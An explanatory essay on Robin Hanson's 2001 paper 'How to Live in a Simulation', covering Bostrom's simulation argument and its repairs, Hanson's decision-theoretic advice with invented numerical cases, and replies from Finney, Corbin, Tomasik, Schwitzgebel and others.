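# Robin Hanson's "How to Live in a Simulation"

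## The paper and the simulation argument behind it

"How to Live in a Simulation" is a short 2001 paper about what people should do differently if their world might be a computer simulation run by their descendants. Robin Hanson, who wrote it, is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. According to his faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he pioneered prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Films such as The Matrix had made the idea of a simulated world familiar. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argued that the mere possibility has a bearing on how to live, even without the specific clue that many people assumed was necessary.

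Hanson argues that people who might be living in a simulation should, all else equal, care less about others, live more for today, make the world look likelier to become rich, expect pivotal events and try harder to take part in them, be more entertaining and praiseworthy, and keep nearby famous people happy and interested. "All else equal" means that other reasons can outweigh any of this advice. He uses "should" to mean only what serves the usual human wants: a long life without much pain for oneself and others, a good reputation, and some influence. He thinks people with these wants, without adopting a new morality, would act a little differently if they took the possibility of a simulation into account.

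For the claim that the possibility deserves attention at all, Hanson relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from what philosophers call substrate-independence, the assumption that a mind needs the right kind of processing but no particular material. Silicon chips could then in principle do what neurons do. Bostrom needs only a weak form of this assumption, that a program would be conscious if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He does not assume that a program must be conscious if it talks and acts like a person.

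Hanson assumes this without arguing for it. Many specialists would grant it. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, 66 participants gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The skeptics among them doubted that experience depends on functional organization in the required way, and anyone who shares that doubt will reject an assumption the argument needs.

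Bostrom next calculates how much computation a simulation of human history would take. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, and he allows each of them 50 years of 30 million seconds. He concludes that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His figures actually multiply out to about ten times that, but the difference doesn't affect his argument, since he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to designs that engineers can already describe, might perform 10⁴² operations per second. It would finish the simulation in a small fraction of a second.

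Bostrom calls such a run an ancestor-simulation, and he calls a civilization posthuman once it has acquired most of the technology that physical law allows. Simulating the surroundings adds little to the computation required. Simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars in little detail, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. They would have to simulate computers more carefully, because users can check the results, but today's computers are trivial by posthuman standards. If an inhabitant did notice a flaw, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation.

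If minds are this cheap to run, the number of them inside simulations could be very large compared with the number outside. Bostrom's formula for the proportion uses four quantities:

- fP is the fraction of civilizations at the human level that survive to become posthuman.
- fI is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that have at least some members with the interest and the means.
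- NI is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

Say that an average civilization has H members before it becomes posthuman. Those H people live outside any simulation. For each such civilization there are, on average, fP × fI × NI ancestor-simulations, and each of these contains another H people. H therefore appears in every term and cancels, which leaves:

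f_sim = (fP × fI × NI) / (fP × fI × NI + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in ten survives (fP = 0.1), that one survivor in a hundred is interested in running ancestor-simulations (fI = 0.01), and that each interested civilization runs a million of them (NI = 1,000,000). Multiplying these gives a thousand simulated histories for every original one, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If only one civilization in a thousand survives, f_sim is still 10/11, or about 0.91. For f_sim to fall to one half, fP × fI would have to be one in a million. A million ancestor-simulations is a modest number, since on the estimates above a single planet-sized computer could run them all in under a minute.

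Because NI is so large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. fP is close to zero: almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman.
2. fI is close to zero: almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim is close to one: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

In a mailing-list reply to a skeptic who demanded numbers, Bostrom (2001) suggested reading "negligible" as 1% and "approaching one" as 99%. These thresholds are consistent if each interested civilization runs a million simulations, since setting fP and fI at 1% each then gives an f_sim of 100/101, or about 99%.

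The argument's last step uses Bostrom's "bland indifference principle" to get from the fraction of people in simulations to what any one person should believe. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about which group you are in, your credence (the probability you assign) that you live in a simulation should be x. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no outward effect. If 30% of the population carried it, a person who had not been tested should put their chance of carrying it at 30%, however much carriers differed from everyone else in other ways.

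The simulation argument yields only the three-way choice, not the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but does not give a figure, and he notes that people who hear the argument often find one of the alternatives obvious, though they disagree about which.

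The first possibility could hold without imminent extinction if humanity stayed near its present level for a very long time or collapsed to a more primitive one. The second requires nearly all advanced civilizations to converge on not running ancestor-simulations. A shared moral objection would achieve this only if someone also enforced a ban on every rich individual who disagreed. Otherwise, practically all posthumans would have to lose the desire to run such simulations. If the third is true, the cosmos we observe is a small part of what exists, and our simulators may be simulated too.

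### Repairs to the formula

The formula contains a mathematical error that went unnoticed for years. Bostrom and Kulczycki showed in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011) that H cancels only if civilizations that run simulations have about as many people in their early phase as those that do not. For example, a universe might contain one civilization that has 1,000 billion members and dies out, and another that becomes posthuman after only 1 billion and runs ten ancestor-simulations. The formula gives an f_sim of 5/6, or 83%, but only 10 billion of the 1,011 billion people, about 1%, live in simulations.

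They offer two repairs, either of which seems good enough. The first assumes that the two sorts of civilization do not differ in population by an astronomical factor. A factor of a million would be acceptable. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion early members, about as many people as have lived on Earth so far, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion for the assumption to fail. The second repair compares only people at the same point in history. If we rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the building of the first one-megahertz processor, each history has exactly one person at rank one billion, whatever its total population. Counting the people at that rank is therefore the same as counting histories, and most histories are simulated if the first two alternatives are false.

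The philosopher David Chalmers raises a harder problem in *Online Appendices for Reality+*. The formula leaves out minds like ours that exist outside both ancestor-simulations and a civilization's early phase. Posthumans might build robots with human-like experiences, or restage human history with living organisms on other planets. If they made enough of these, most minds like ours would be unsimulated even though all three of Bostrom's alternatives were false. The physical resources required give some reason to doubt that this would happen, but Bostrom's argument would need that as an extra premise.

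Chalmers also finds it arbitrary that Bostrom lists extinction and lack of interest as alternatives while treating the possibility of conscious computers as an assumption. His own version puts everything into the conclusion, which is that we should be highly confident that either we live in a simulation, simulations of humanlike beings are impossible, or few humanlike beings outside simulations will create them. This claim is weaker and safer than Bostrom's, and it still allows that we may live in a simulation, which is all Hanson needs.

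### From a private draft to print

Bostrom recalls in the FAQ that he tried a rough version of the idea on colleagues during conference coffee breaks for a couple of years, then saw how to make it rigorous while walking to the gym at Yale. He wrote it up and circulated a draft privately. Hanson read it and wrote his own paper in response.

Hanson (2001) announced the paper on 13 March 2001 in a message titled *How To Live In A Simulation* on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. He said he had never seen anyone take the idea seriously enough to ask how one should live. A few hours later, Finney (2001) replied with a February 1996 post in which another list member, Lee Corbin, had done so. Corbin had imagined learning for certain that the whole world was a program and that the people in it did not really exist. He expected to stop caring about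 their feelings, except where rudeness would bring retaliation. Hanson (2001) agreed the same day that Corbin had taken the idea seriously, though he disagreed with some of Corbin's assessments. Unlike Corbin, Hanson asked what to do when one only might be in a simulation.

The header of Hanson's paper dates the first version to 14 March 2001, a day after the announcement, and the revised version to 26 June. On 17 September, Walker (2001), editor-in-chief of *The Journal of Evolution and Technology*, announced the paper's publication in the journal, whose contents list places it in volume 7.

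Bostrom (2001), in *New website*, told the list on 1 December that he had just finished his paper, an earlier version of which had been "leaked" and discussed there. The paper came out in the Philosophical Quarterly in 2003, about two years after Hanson's response to it was published. In a footnote, Bostrom directs readers to Hanson for reflections on the consequences of the third alternative, and says that a privately circulated earlier version of the paper sparked them.

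### What to hope for

In the first version of his paper, Hanson joked that people should hope they are living in a simulation, in proportion to how much they want rich descendants. He added a smiley, and the joke does not appear in the June revision. It rests on a serious inference that rich descendants with tastes like ours would probably run many simulations of people like us, in which case we are probably in one.

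Bostrom (2001) took the remark seriously in his reply on 13 March. Anyone who hopes humanity will become posthuman has to hope the first alternative is false, which leaves the second and third. Bostrom thought the second would be best, because simulators may often end a simulation when it requires a lot of resources. In another message that evening, he explained that a posthuman civilization takes far more resources to simulate than a human one, so the simulators may stop just as their subjects are about to become posthuman.

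The joke conflates our descendants with those of the original humans. If we live in a simulation, the original humans' descendants did become rich, but ours may never get the chance. Under the second alternative, our descendants can become rich and nobody could switch them off. That alternative requires practically all posthuman civilizations to have lost a typical human motive, or to have found a way to stop anyone from acting on it.

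How strongly we should prefer the second alternative depends on how likely simulators are to end simulations, and Bostrom has become more guarded about this. In 2001 he saw "a good likelihood" that they would often do so because of the resources simulations use. In the 2003 paper, he writes that we may hope for the third alternative because it makes the first less probable, unless limits on computing make termination likely. In the FAQ he adds that simulators could instead stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, and that ending the civilization need not mean ending the individuals in it. If simulators behave like that, living in a simulation is much less gloomy.

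In his revised text, Hanson dropped the hope but kept the inference that the more we expect rich descendants who are interested in simulating us, the more we should expect that we are living in a simulation.

### Belief and action

Brooks (2002) covered both papers for New Scientist in *Life's a sim and then you're deleted* and presented them as a quarrel, with Bostrom telling people to carry on as before and Hanson telling them to do everything possible to avoid deletion. That makes Hanson sound more drastic than he was, because his advice depends heavily on the qualifier "all else equal". Bostrom did think the advice carried little weight, but the two papers mostly answer different questions. Bostrom asks what we should believe about our place in the world and the future of our species, while Hanson asks how those beliefs should affect what we do.

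Bostrom builds his formula on ancestor-simulations, which cover everyone, whereas Hanson expects that many simulations will cover only some people, places or times in full detail. He also expects that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be made for storytelling and entertainment. His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, staged for one guest from the future and planned to last a single night. This difference matters a good deal for his advice. If every simulation faithfully reproduced all of human history, including the indefinite future, Hanson thinks the possibility of living in one would matter only to people who want to influence "real" history or to have "real" people think well of them.

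Bostrom's third alternative is that almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. Hanson's argument requires only a credence above zero that we live in one, and some action whose consequences would be different in a simulation and would matter to the person acting. Someone who puts the chance at 1% therefore has the same reasons as someone who puts it at 50%, but weaker ones.

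## Weighing the chance of being simulated

Hanson gets from a credence to a piece of advice by ordinary decision theory. Hanson says that decisions should rest on a weighted average over the worlds a person might be living in. His procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as a good outcome. Hanson takes the usual human wants as given.
2. Assign a credence, p, to living in a simulation.
3. Guess what kinds of simulation there are, and how common each is, by analogy with the simulations people make today and their reasons for making them.
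4. Estimate what an act would achieve in each kind of world, and average the results.

He gives the rule in words. Written as an equation, it is:

value of an act = (1 − p) × its value if the world is real + p × its average value across kinds of simulation

Hanson's final average weights each kind of simulation by the chance of being in that kind, given that one is in a simulation. He admits that future simulations will differ from today's in ways nobody anticipates, and he offers the analogy between them only as a rough guide.

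### Whole histories and single parties

If every simulation replayed the whole of human history, the rule would yield almost no advice, because most acts would be worth as much in a simulation as in the real world. Retirement savings would pay for a simulated old age just as they would for a real one, and help for the poor would reach people who feel hunger as we do. If an act is worth V either way, the rule gives (1 − p) × V + p × V, which equals V for any p. Hanson adds that affecting the "real" world outside is harder than it seems, because people in a simulation can do so only through whoever is watching it.

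Hanson expects smaller simulations because full detail takes a lot of computing power. Engineers who simulate a vibrating airplane wing compute it more finely where it bends most, and simulators of history could likewise simulate some people and places in less detail. Varying the detail is harder when real people are walking around inside the simulation, so he expects role-playing simulations to have edges in space and time where they stop.

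Hanson illustrates this with the party at the turn of the millennium. At the start, the simulation might contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the visitor from the future left to wander the city, the simulators might erase the other guests and create people on the street instead. A simulated guest who knew this and wanted to live would discourage anyone from leaving and make sure everyone had a good time, in case the visitor got bored and ended the simulation early. Such a guest would also have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would include neither.

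Nobody knows their own situation in such detail. Hanson claims that a piece of advice is still worth following if, on average, it would also help in the other possible simulations. "Don't let the visitor get bored" might meet that condition, but "Keep people in the building" probably would not, since in some other simulation the important visitor is out in the street.

Two members of the Extropians list doubted that simulations would be so small. Lee Corbin thought that they would mainly be used to answer historical questions, and that history might be too chaotic to get right without simulating a billion people or more. Hanson agreed that this might be true of such questions, but replied that someone studying a particular battle might not need the whole world, and that someone who only wanted a party would need little beyond the party itself. Hal Finney asked how a simulation could begin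 with adults partway through their lives. He argued that if the simulators can't tell how people will behave without running a simulation, they can't invent realistic memories for them either. This is a difficulty for a simulation that starts from nothing, but simulators who had already run one long history could perhaps copy their party guests from it, and a simulation made for entertainment can tolerate some mistakes.

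The average also depends on how many people live in each kind of simulation. Bostrom points out that you should not think you are in a simulation of a small group unless such simulations are much more numerous than complete ones. Simulators would have to run a party of 100 guests a billion times to match the 100 billion people in one ancestor-simulation. If running brains takes nearly all the computing, a billion ten-hour parties would need only roughly one forty-thousandth of the computing that the ancestor-simulation needs. But each guest would exist for only ten hours, so if we count hours of experience instead of people, parties match whole histories only when simulators devote as much computing to them. Hanson's analogy with today's entertainment suggests that they might, but he does not make this calculation.

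### An invented case

Suppose that someone at a dinner is thinking of telling an outrageous story. (The case and its numbers are invented.) If the world is real, the story costs the teller 10 units of whatever they value, mostly in embarrassment. In one tenth of simulations it brings a gain of G, because the simulators enjoy it and keep the simulation going. In the other nine tenths it has no net effect. With p at 0.2:

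value of telling the story = 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0.1 × G = −8 + 0.02 × G

The story is worth telling only if G is more than 400, forty times the embarrassment. Now suppose the story loses 60 in another tenth of simulations, say because those simulators dislike showing off. This adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.2, so G has to exceed 460.

If 10 is the value of one pleasant evening, 400 is the value of forty, and a story that kept the simulation running for another two months would be worth telling. But one story will seldom change the simulators' decision. If it does so once in a thousand times, the extra life has to be worth 40,000 evenings, or about 110 years of them. With these numbers, the rule mostly favors entertaining acts that require almost no sacrifice.

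### How high to set p

Hanson gave no figure for p in 2001, and he has since said he doubts he is living in a simulation. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people in the future probably won't be that interested in us, since people today spend very little time simulating the lives of typical farmers or foragers. He did not withdraw the paper's advice, and in the same interview he complained that nobody else had analyzed how to live differently given the chance of being simulated. He saw this as a sign that people don't take the subject seriously.

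Hanson (2020), in *Sim Argument Confidence*, gives further reasons for the doubt. Descendants who adapt to a new environment will probably become rather different from us, and will prefer simulations of creatures like themselves. They may also live near subsistence, whereas in 2001 he had assumed they would be rich. If a conscious simulated person costs nearly as much to support as a descendant, they could afford few such people for entertainment. Interest in the past also fades quickly. By his account, world population halves with each thousand years we go back through the farming era, while interest in stories and games about those times falls by much more than half.

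One reader answered the last point with Google search trends, in which ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece attract about as much interest as the Renaissance or the First World War. Interest seems to concentrate on a few favorite periods rather than fade steadily with time, and ours could turn out to be one of them.

Hanson has also put the fading into a formula. Assume that the population grows exponentially forever, that simulated ancestors always make up a constant fraction a of it, and that interest in any era falls b times as fast as the population grows. Each later generation is larger and so runs more simulations, but a smaller share of them is about us. If b is greater than 1, the total over the whole future stays finite, and the number of simulated people per original person in our era is:

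F = a × b / (b − 1)

The chance of being simulated is then F / (F + 1). If a is 10% and b is 1.2, F is 0.6 and the chance is 3/8. If a is 0.1%, the chance is about 0.6%. A delay before anyone can run such simulations lowers the chance further. Hanson concludes that we are most likely not simulated ancestors.

However, the result is very sensitive to b. If a stays at 0.1%, setting b to 1.001 gives even odds. If b is 1 or less, F has no limit and the result is again Bostrom's near-certainty.

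A commenter on Hanson's blog disputed the assumption that interest keeps fading at a fixed rate. A physics textbook written a billion years from now will still have to describe protons and neutrons, and a history of science will still have to cover the people who discovered them. Economic growth can also double only a limited number of times, so a mature society that studied each doubling equally would give more than 1% of that study to the last few centuries, however large its population became. The argument seems right about attention, and it makes a constant b hard to defend over very long periods. It is less convincing about simulations, because most work on history involves no detailed simulation of anyone. If our era does survive mainly as a subject for scholars, p would be higher, but being entertaining would help in a smaller share of simulations.

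The value of p can also differ from person to person. In his post, Hanson makes a possible exception for especially interesting people. Bostrom similarly suggests in the FAQ that world-famous people may have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation, if simulators run many partial simulations centered on such people, though he calls this reasoning murky.

Opinion polls don't narrow the range much. Hanson asked his Twitter followers to choose among Bostrom's three alternatives and a fourth option, that Bostrom was wrong. 40% chose the fourth and the rest split about evenly, so roughly one in five chose living in a simulation. When he asked for probabilities instead, the median for living in a simulation was 0.11%. He estimated the medians by fitting curves that ignore the 100% ceiling (another option came out at 347%), so the exact figure means little, but the two ways of asking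 gave very different results. A comment on the LessWrong post *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* reports a median of 5% from the forum's 2011 survey.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends dividing credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which puts p at about one third. An argument by the philosopher Teruji Thomas might push p higher. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper "Simulation Expectation", Thomas argues directly that we are living in a simulation, a question Bostrom's argument leaves open.

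In the first version of the dinner story, G has to exceed 100 × (1 − p) / p. The credences above give very different thresholds:

| Credence p | Where it comes from | G must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Bostrom's even split | 200 |
| 20% | The invented case | 400 |
| 5% | LessWrong survey, 2011 | 1,900 |
| 0.6% | Hanson's formula with a = 0.1%, b = 1.2 | about 16,700 |
| 0.11% | Median in Hanson's poll | about 90,800 |

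Someone who shares Hanson's later doubts needs a prize dozens of times larger than someone who follows Bostrom does.

### What simulators might want

Finney raised the first objection, to the third step, guessing the kinds of simulation. In his first reply to Hanson, he noted that the paper contained 21 "if"s and that everything depended on the motives of whoever runs the simulation. He thought there was a plausible scenario for almost every point in which the opposite advice would apply, and concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to say anything meaningful about what to do. He also questioned the first step, in which Hanson assumes that a simulated person should want the simulation to last. Finney suggested that such a person might prefer that the simulators rerun it often, or that they copy its inhabitants into the real world.

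Hanson replied that people raise the same objection to most discussions of the future, including those about interstellar colonization. He granted it was a concern but said we should do the best we can and concentrate on the predictions we are most confident of.

Hanson followed this policy two days later when he replied to Mark Walker, who had also argued that the right behavior depends on what the experimenters want to see. Walker said that if they want people who are unaware of the simulation, we should act as if we weren't in one. Hanson chose the motive he could reason about most easily, which was wanting to learn about one's own past. He argued that simulators with this motive would want as many people to suspect a simulation as suspected one in the real past, and no one to have proof.

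Under this rule, Finney's opposing scenarios cancel a piece of advice only if they are about as likely and as weighty as Hanson's. In the invented case, the simulators who disliked the story were as common as those who enjoyed it, but they did less harm than the others did good, so they raised the threshold only from 400 to 460. For some advice the two sides may well balance, and where we have no idea which is heavier, the average gives no guidance. Hanson's comparison with other forecasts is also a little generous to his own. Predictions about interstellar travel can at least be based on known physics, whereas predictions about simulators' tastes rest almost entirely on the analogy with ours.

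Other critics complain that Hanson generalizes from fiction and assumes the simulators are human. The first complaint seems unfair. He borrows the premise from films, but his evidence about simulations is what people do with models, games and role-playing. The second is more serious. One comment on the LessWrong post observes that if the characters in our own games were conscious, many would conclude that our world is full of orcs and elves.

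The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a different reason to doubt that the simulators would be our descendants. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, he argues that a computer inside our universe can only simulate something smaller than our universe, so anyone simulating us presumably lives in a larger one. He accepts that there are ways around this, for instance if distant galaxies are simulated only roughly, as Bostrom supposes, but he finds them confusing. Even if he is right, beings in a larger universe could still resemble us, though we would have less reason to expect it.

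Bostrom concedes most of this. He says it is unclear how we could estimate whether our simulators resemble us, except by speculating about their motives, and that he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there. Hanson can give the same reason for concentrating on descendants, but it only justifies studying that case first, and the other cases still belong in the average. If half of all simulations came from beings whose tastes we can't guess at all, the share that reward an entertaining story would fall from a tenth to a twentieth, and the threshold at p = 0.2 would double to 800.

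### Bostrom's verdict

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom calls the implications of living in a simulation "not all that radical". He argues that ordinary empirical study of our world is still the best guide to how posthuman creators have set it up, and that the less confident we are of understanding posthumans, the less we should revise our other beliefs. He expects this to change if we learn more about posthuman motives and resources. In a reply published in Schwitzgebel's *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom takes the same view, calling the practical import perhaps "relatively slight" at first but likely to grow as the analysis improves.

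In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom writes that Hanson's considerations may well be sound as far as they go, but that they are "quite weak" and that other considerations partly counterbalance or outweigh them. He thinks people in a simulation should, to a first approximation, do what they would do outside one, and recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to other people and animals. He allows that there might be many weak or subtle implications, and thinks the subject may matter more for how we create superintelligent machines. The chance that we are not in a simulation further weakens the implications for everyday life.

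None of this contradicts Hanson's rule. That last discount is the rule's own factor p, and "weak" is a judgment about the sizes of the numbers that go into the rule. Hanson claimed only that his advice holds all else equal, so it can hold and still be weak. The disagreement is about whether the advice, after these discounts, is strong enough to change anything a person does. Bostrom does not say in the FAQ which pieces of the advice he considers outweighed.

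## Living for today and caring less about others

Hanson's advice to live more for today and care less about others depends more on the computing power simulations require, and less on simulators' tastes, than his other advice does. Simulators can save computing power by ending a simulation early or leaving most people out of it, so anyone who might live in such a simulation has some reason to give less weight to the future and to people who may not be simulated.

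### Why a simulation might stop early

Hanson argues that if few simulations run through all of human history, a simulated world is more likely to end soon than a real one. He concludes that people who might live in a simulation should care less about their own future and humanity's, even if they have little idea how long a typical simulation lasts.

Robert Bradbury, whose work on giant computers gave Bostrom the figure of 10⁴² operations per second, objected on the Extropians list. He argued that simulators might want to learn how civilizations cope with runaway technological change, which would require letting a simulation continue through it. He thought such computers could easily handle this. Hanson granted that many simulations would go all the way through, but replied that the later part takes vastly more computing than the earlier part, so there should be many more simulations of people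 like us than of a civilization advanced enough to run simulations itself. The ratio between these numbers determines the chance that our own simulation will get that far.

Suppose simulators run a million simulations that reach the present, and continue a thousand of them into the period that takes far more computing power to simulate. Someone living now in one of the million has a one in a thousand chance that their world will reach that period. This doesn't show that the end is near, because next year takes about as much computing power to simulate as this year, and the amount rises steeply only once the inhabitants' machines become demanding to simulate. Bostrom notes that simulating our computers might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains.

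Brian Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, expects short simulations to outnumber long ones for a more general reason. Most computer processes and companies are short-lived while a few last very long, and he expects simulations to be similar. Errors also accumulate, so a long simulation may drift further from the history it started with.

Peter Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, expects simulators to stop a simulation when simulation technology becomes widely available to the people inside, because nested simulations would eventually overload the computer that runs them all. He calculates that if each simulation ran a million others, sixteen generations would produce 10⁹⁶ of them, ten thousand times the number of bits of information available in the real universe. In his abstract, which Laboratorium's *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* (2006)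 reprints, he estimates that this will happen in 2050 and concludes that planning beyond then would be futile. But Bostrom has pointed out that simulators could also prevent the overload by capping the inhabitants' computing power. Jenkins's conclusion also holds only for someone certain of being simulated.

Finney saw a reason for optimism in the same premises. If our descendants are simulating us, human history must have lasted long enough for simulations to become common, whereas a real human history might end soon. Hanson answered "Good point", but he kept the advice in his June revision. Although simulators could still shut down a copy of human history, the original humans' survival affects which world is riskier. If the real world has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year, and a faithful simulation avoids that danger because the original humans did, then the simulated world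 is riskier only if its yearly chance of being shut down is higher than that.

Finney also thought that the world was becoming faster, more complex and more interesting, which suggested that the simulation would continue for some time. Hanson replied that this reasoning applies only to simulations made for the sake of the whole world. Someone who asked for a simulated party might end the simulation when the party got boring, whatever was happening elsewhere.

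In *Innocence Lost*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) describes how people of the future might use a drug or a brain implant to spend a day in the past, forgetting who they were. If 10,000 generations of 10 billion people each spent one day as somebody in 2002, there would be about fifty imitation days for every day that anyone really lived that year. These visitors would wake up at the end of the day rather than die, though Dainton warns that their 2002 personalities might not survive.

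### Saving for retirement

How much should any of this matter to someone deciding whether to save? Take an invented case in which the credence p is 0.2 and every simulation has a 5% chance of termination each year. To isolate the effect, assume that the real world is sure to last. Then:

chance that the world lasts n years = (1 − p) + p × 0.95ⁿ

Over 30 years this comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.215, or about 84%. This is equivalent to discounting the future by an extra 0.6% a year, which would lower a saver's effective return after inflation from, say, 3% a year to about 2.4%. That may justify saving slightly differently, but it is hardly a reason to stop.

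| Years ahead | Chance that the world lasts | Equivalent extra discount per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.2% |

For a fixed p, the weight on the future is always at least 1 − p, here 80%, because the contribution from simulations can't be less than zero. Even if Jenkins were right that every simulation stops in 2050, a plan for 2060 would keep four fifths of its value. At Bostrom's p of one third it would keep two thirds, and at the 0.6% from Hanson's formula it would keep 99.4%. The table also shows that the argument favors this year over thirty years from now, but gives almost no reason to favor the next century over the one after it.

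A saver who reached the thirtieth year could lower p from 20% to about 5%, since most simulations would have ended by then. This assumes the saver's memories of those years are real, but simulators might have invented them.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *1% Skepticism*, describes using this sort of doubt to settle a close decision. One spring Sunday he was undecided between weeding his garden and reading Borges. He gives each option a total value of 3, but most of the value of reading comes at once, while weeding is worth -1 now and 4 later. He then allows a 1% chance that he is dreaming, in a short simulation or otherwise badly mistaken about the world, in which case the later benefits have only a 50% chance of arriving. This lowers reading to 2.995 and weeding to 2.980, so he read. If the later benefit of weeding had been 4.02 instead of 4, he should have weeded.

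He also describes a turbulent flight into New York, during which he put the chance of a fatal crash at perhaps one in a million. His credence that he was in a short-lived simulation was about one in a thousand, which made him at least ten times more likely to die that day because the simulation ended than because the plane crashed. But he could do nothing about either danger, so he had no reason to behave differently.

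### Helping now or later

Losing a fifth of the future's value matters even less to altruists who think most of the good they can do lies in the far future. If that future may contain astronomically many minds, four fifths of its value is still enormous.

Tomasik thinks this reply fails because it treats a person as only one of their copies. If many simulated versions of you reason exactly as you do, they make the same decisions. When you help people or animals now, your copies do the same in every simulation that includes those beings and lasts long enough. Work aimed at the far future does good only when done by copies that have a far future, and Tomasik assumes, as an approximation, that these are the unsimulated ones.

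He compares the two kinds of help using five quantities:

- N is the amount of conscious experience that an average advanced civilization will create.
- E is the amount on Earth over the next century or two.
- F is the share of N that goes into full simulations of planets about to colonize space, as ours may be.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
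- D is a discount for the difficulty of improving the far future reliably.

Without simulations, far-future help would be N × T × D / E times as valuable as near-term help. With them, only a fraction E / (N × F + E) of your copies are unsimulated. Multiplying the two gives:

far-future value / near-term value = T × D / (F + E/N)

Since E/N is perhaps less than 10⁻³⁰, this is roughly T × D / F, which doesn't depend on the size of the future. A larger future makes far-future work more valuable, but it also contains proportionally more simulated copies, who can only help in the near term.

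With Tomasik's rough guesses of 10⁴ for T, 10⁻³ for D and 10⁻⁶ for F, far-future work is still about ten million times as valuable as short-term work. If N is 10³⁰ times E, it would have been 10³¹ times as valuable without simulations. He says other inputs could reverse the result, but they would have to include a lower T or D, because F is a share and can't exceed 1. With T × D at 10, far-future work stays at least ten times as valuable however many simulations there are.

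Tomasik's argument also requires that a good deed repeated in a thousand simulations counts a thousand times. He rejects the view, which some people hold, that many copies of an experience matter little more than one, and he expects that most simulations would differ in their details anyway. He favors a mixture of near-term work, far-future work and research on the question.

Tomasik thus turns Hanson's point about time into a reason to do more for those alive now. That reason holds only if they really exist and can benefit, which Hanson's advice about other people gives reason to doubt.

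### People far away

Hanson suggests that simulators might take shortcuts when simulating people far from anyone who interests them. They might generate these people's behavior at random from the statistics of earlier simulations, or replay "cached" records of people they simulated before. Some members of a crowd might be very simple programs that wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did. If you care less about such fakes than about real people, he says, you should care less about how your actions affect the rest of the world. The cached people may have had feelings when first simulated, but your actions now couldn't change those feelings.

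Lee Corbin had reached a harsher conclusion in "The VR Solipsist", the 1996 post that Finney sent to the list. Corbin imagined a simulated world so realistic that he could starve in it, so he would still need his job and stay polite to colleagues. But if an old friend were looking forward to a visit that Corbin didn't want, Corbin would say he was busy. He would also stop worrying about the poor, the sick and the victims of war, and improve the world only where he benefited. He had the impression that many people would change nothing, and asked whether he was just old-fashioned.

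Corbin's conclusions follow from his stipulation that nobody else exists. Hanson wasn't certain of this, and Finney doubted that even the possibility made sense. Finney took Hanson to mean that other people might be zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that act conscious but aren't. Many philosophers think zombies are impossible, and if they are right, living in a simulation can't make it more likely that other people are zombies. Finney added that the practical reasons for treating others well would still apply in a faithful simulation, whether or not the simulators punished bad behavior.

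Hanson replied that he had "much cruder things" in mind. This avoids the objection but limits the advice to people we don't know, because a program that mumbles about vegetables can pass for a person on the far side of a crowd but couldn't hold a conversation.

### A hundred billion to one

The most extreme shortcut is a me-simulation, in which only one person is fully simulated and everyone else is what Bostrom calls a shadow-person, modeled just well enough that the one real mind notices nothing. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, while a me-simulation contains one. If simulators run A ancestor-simulations and M me-simulations, most simulated people are in me-simulations only if:

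M > 100 billion × A

Me-simulations also take much less computing, so simulators could run more of them to offset this ratio. Brains take up nearly all the computing, so if shadow-people and scenery took none, simulators could run 100 billion me-simulations with the computing needed for one ancestor-simulation. Devoting equal computing to each type would then produce equal numbers of simulated people. If shadow-people and scenery took nine times as much computing as the one real brain, the same equal split would put only one simulated person in eleven in a me-simulation. Lifelong me-simulations could therefore hold more people than ancestor-simulations only if simulators chose to devote more total computing to them.

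Bostrom doubts that shadow-people would take so little computing. He is unsure how much they would save, or whether anything could behave just like a human without being conscious. In his 2011 email exchange with Schwitzgebel, he added that if nothing could, the realistic people around us are evidence against me-simulations. Schwitzgebel replied that he had been alone in his office for half an hour, and that a program without consciousness could probably have faked his contact with people over the internet. Simulating one mind for half an hour takes only about one 800,000th of the computing needed to simulate it for a lifetime. Bostrom broadly agreed that the question was open.

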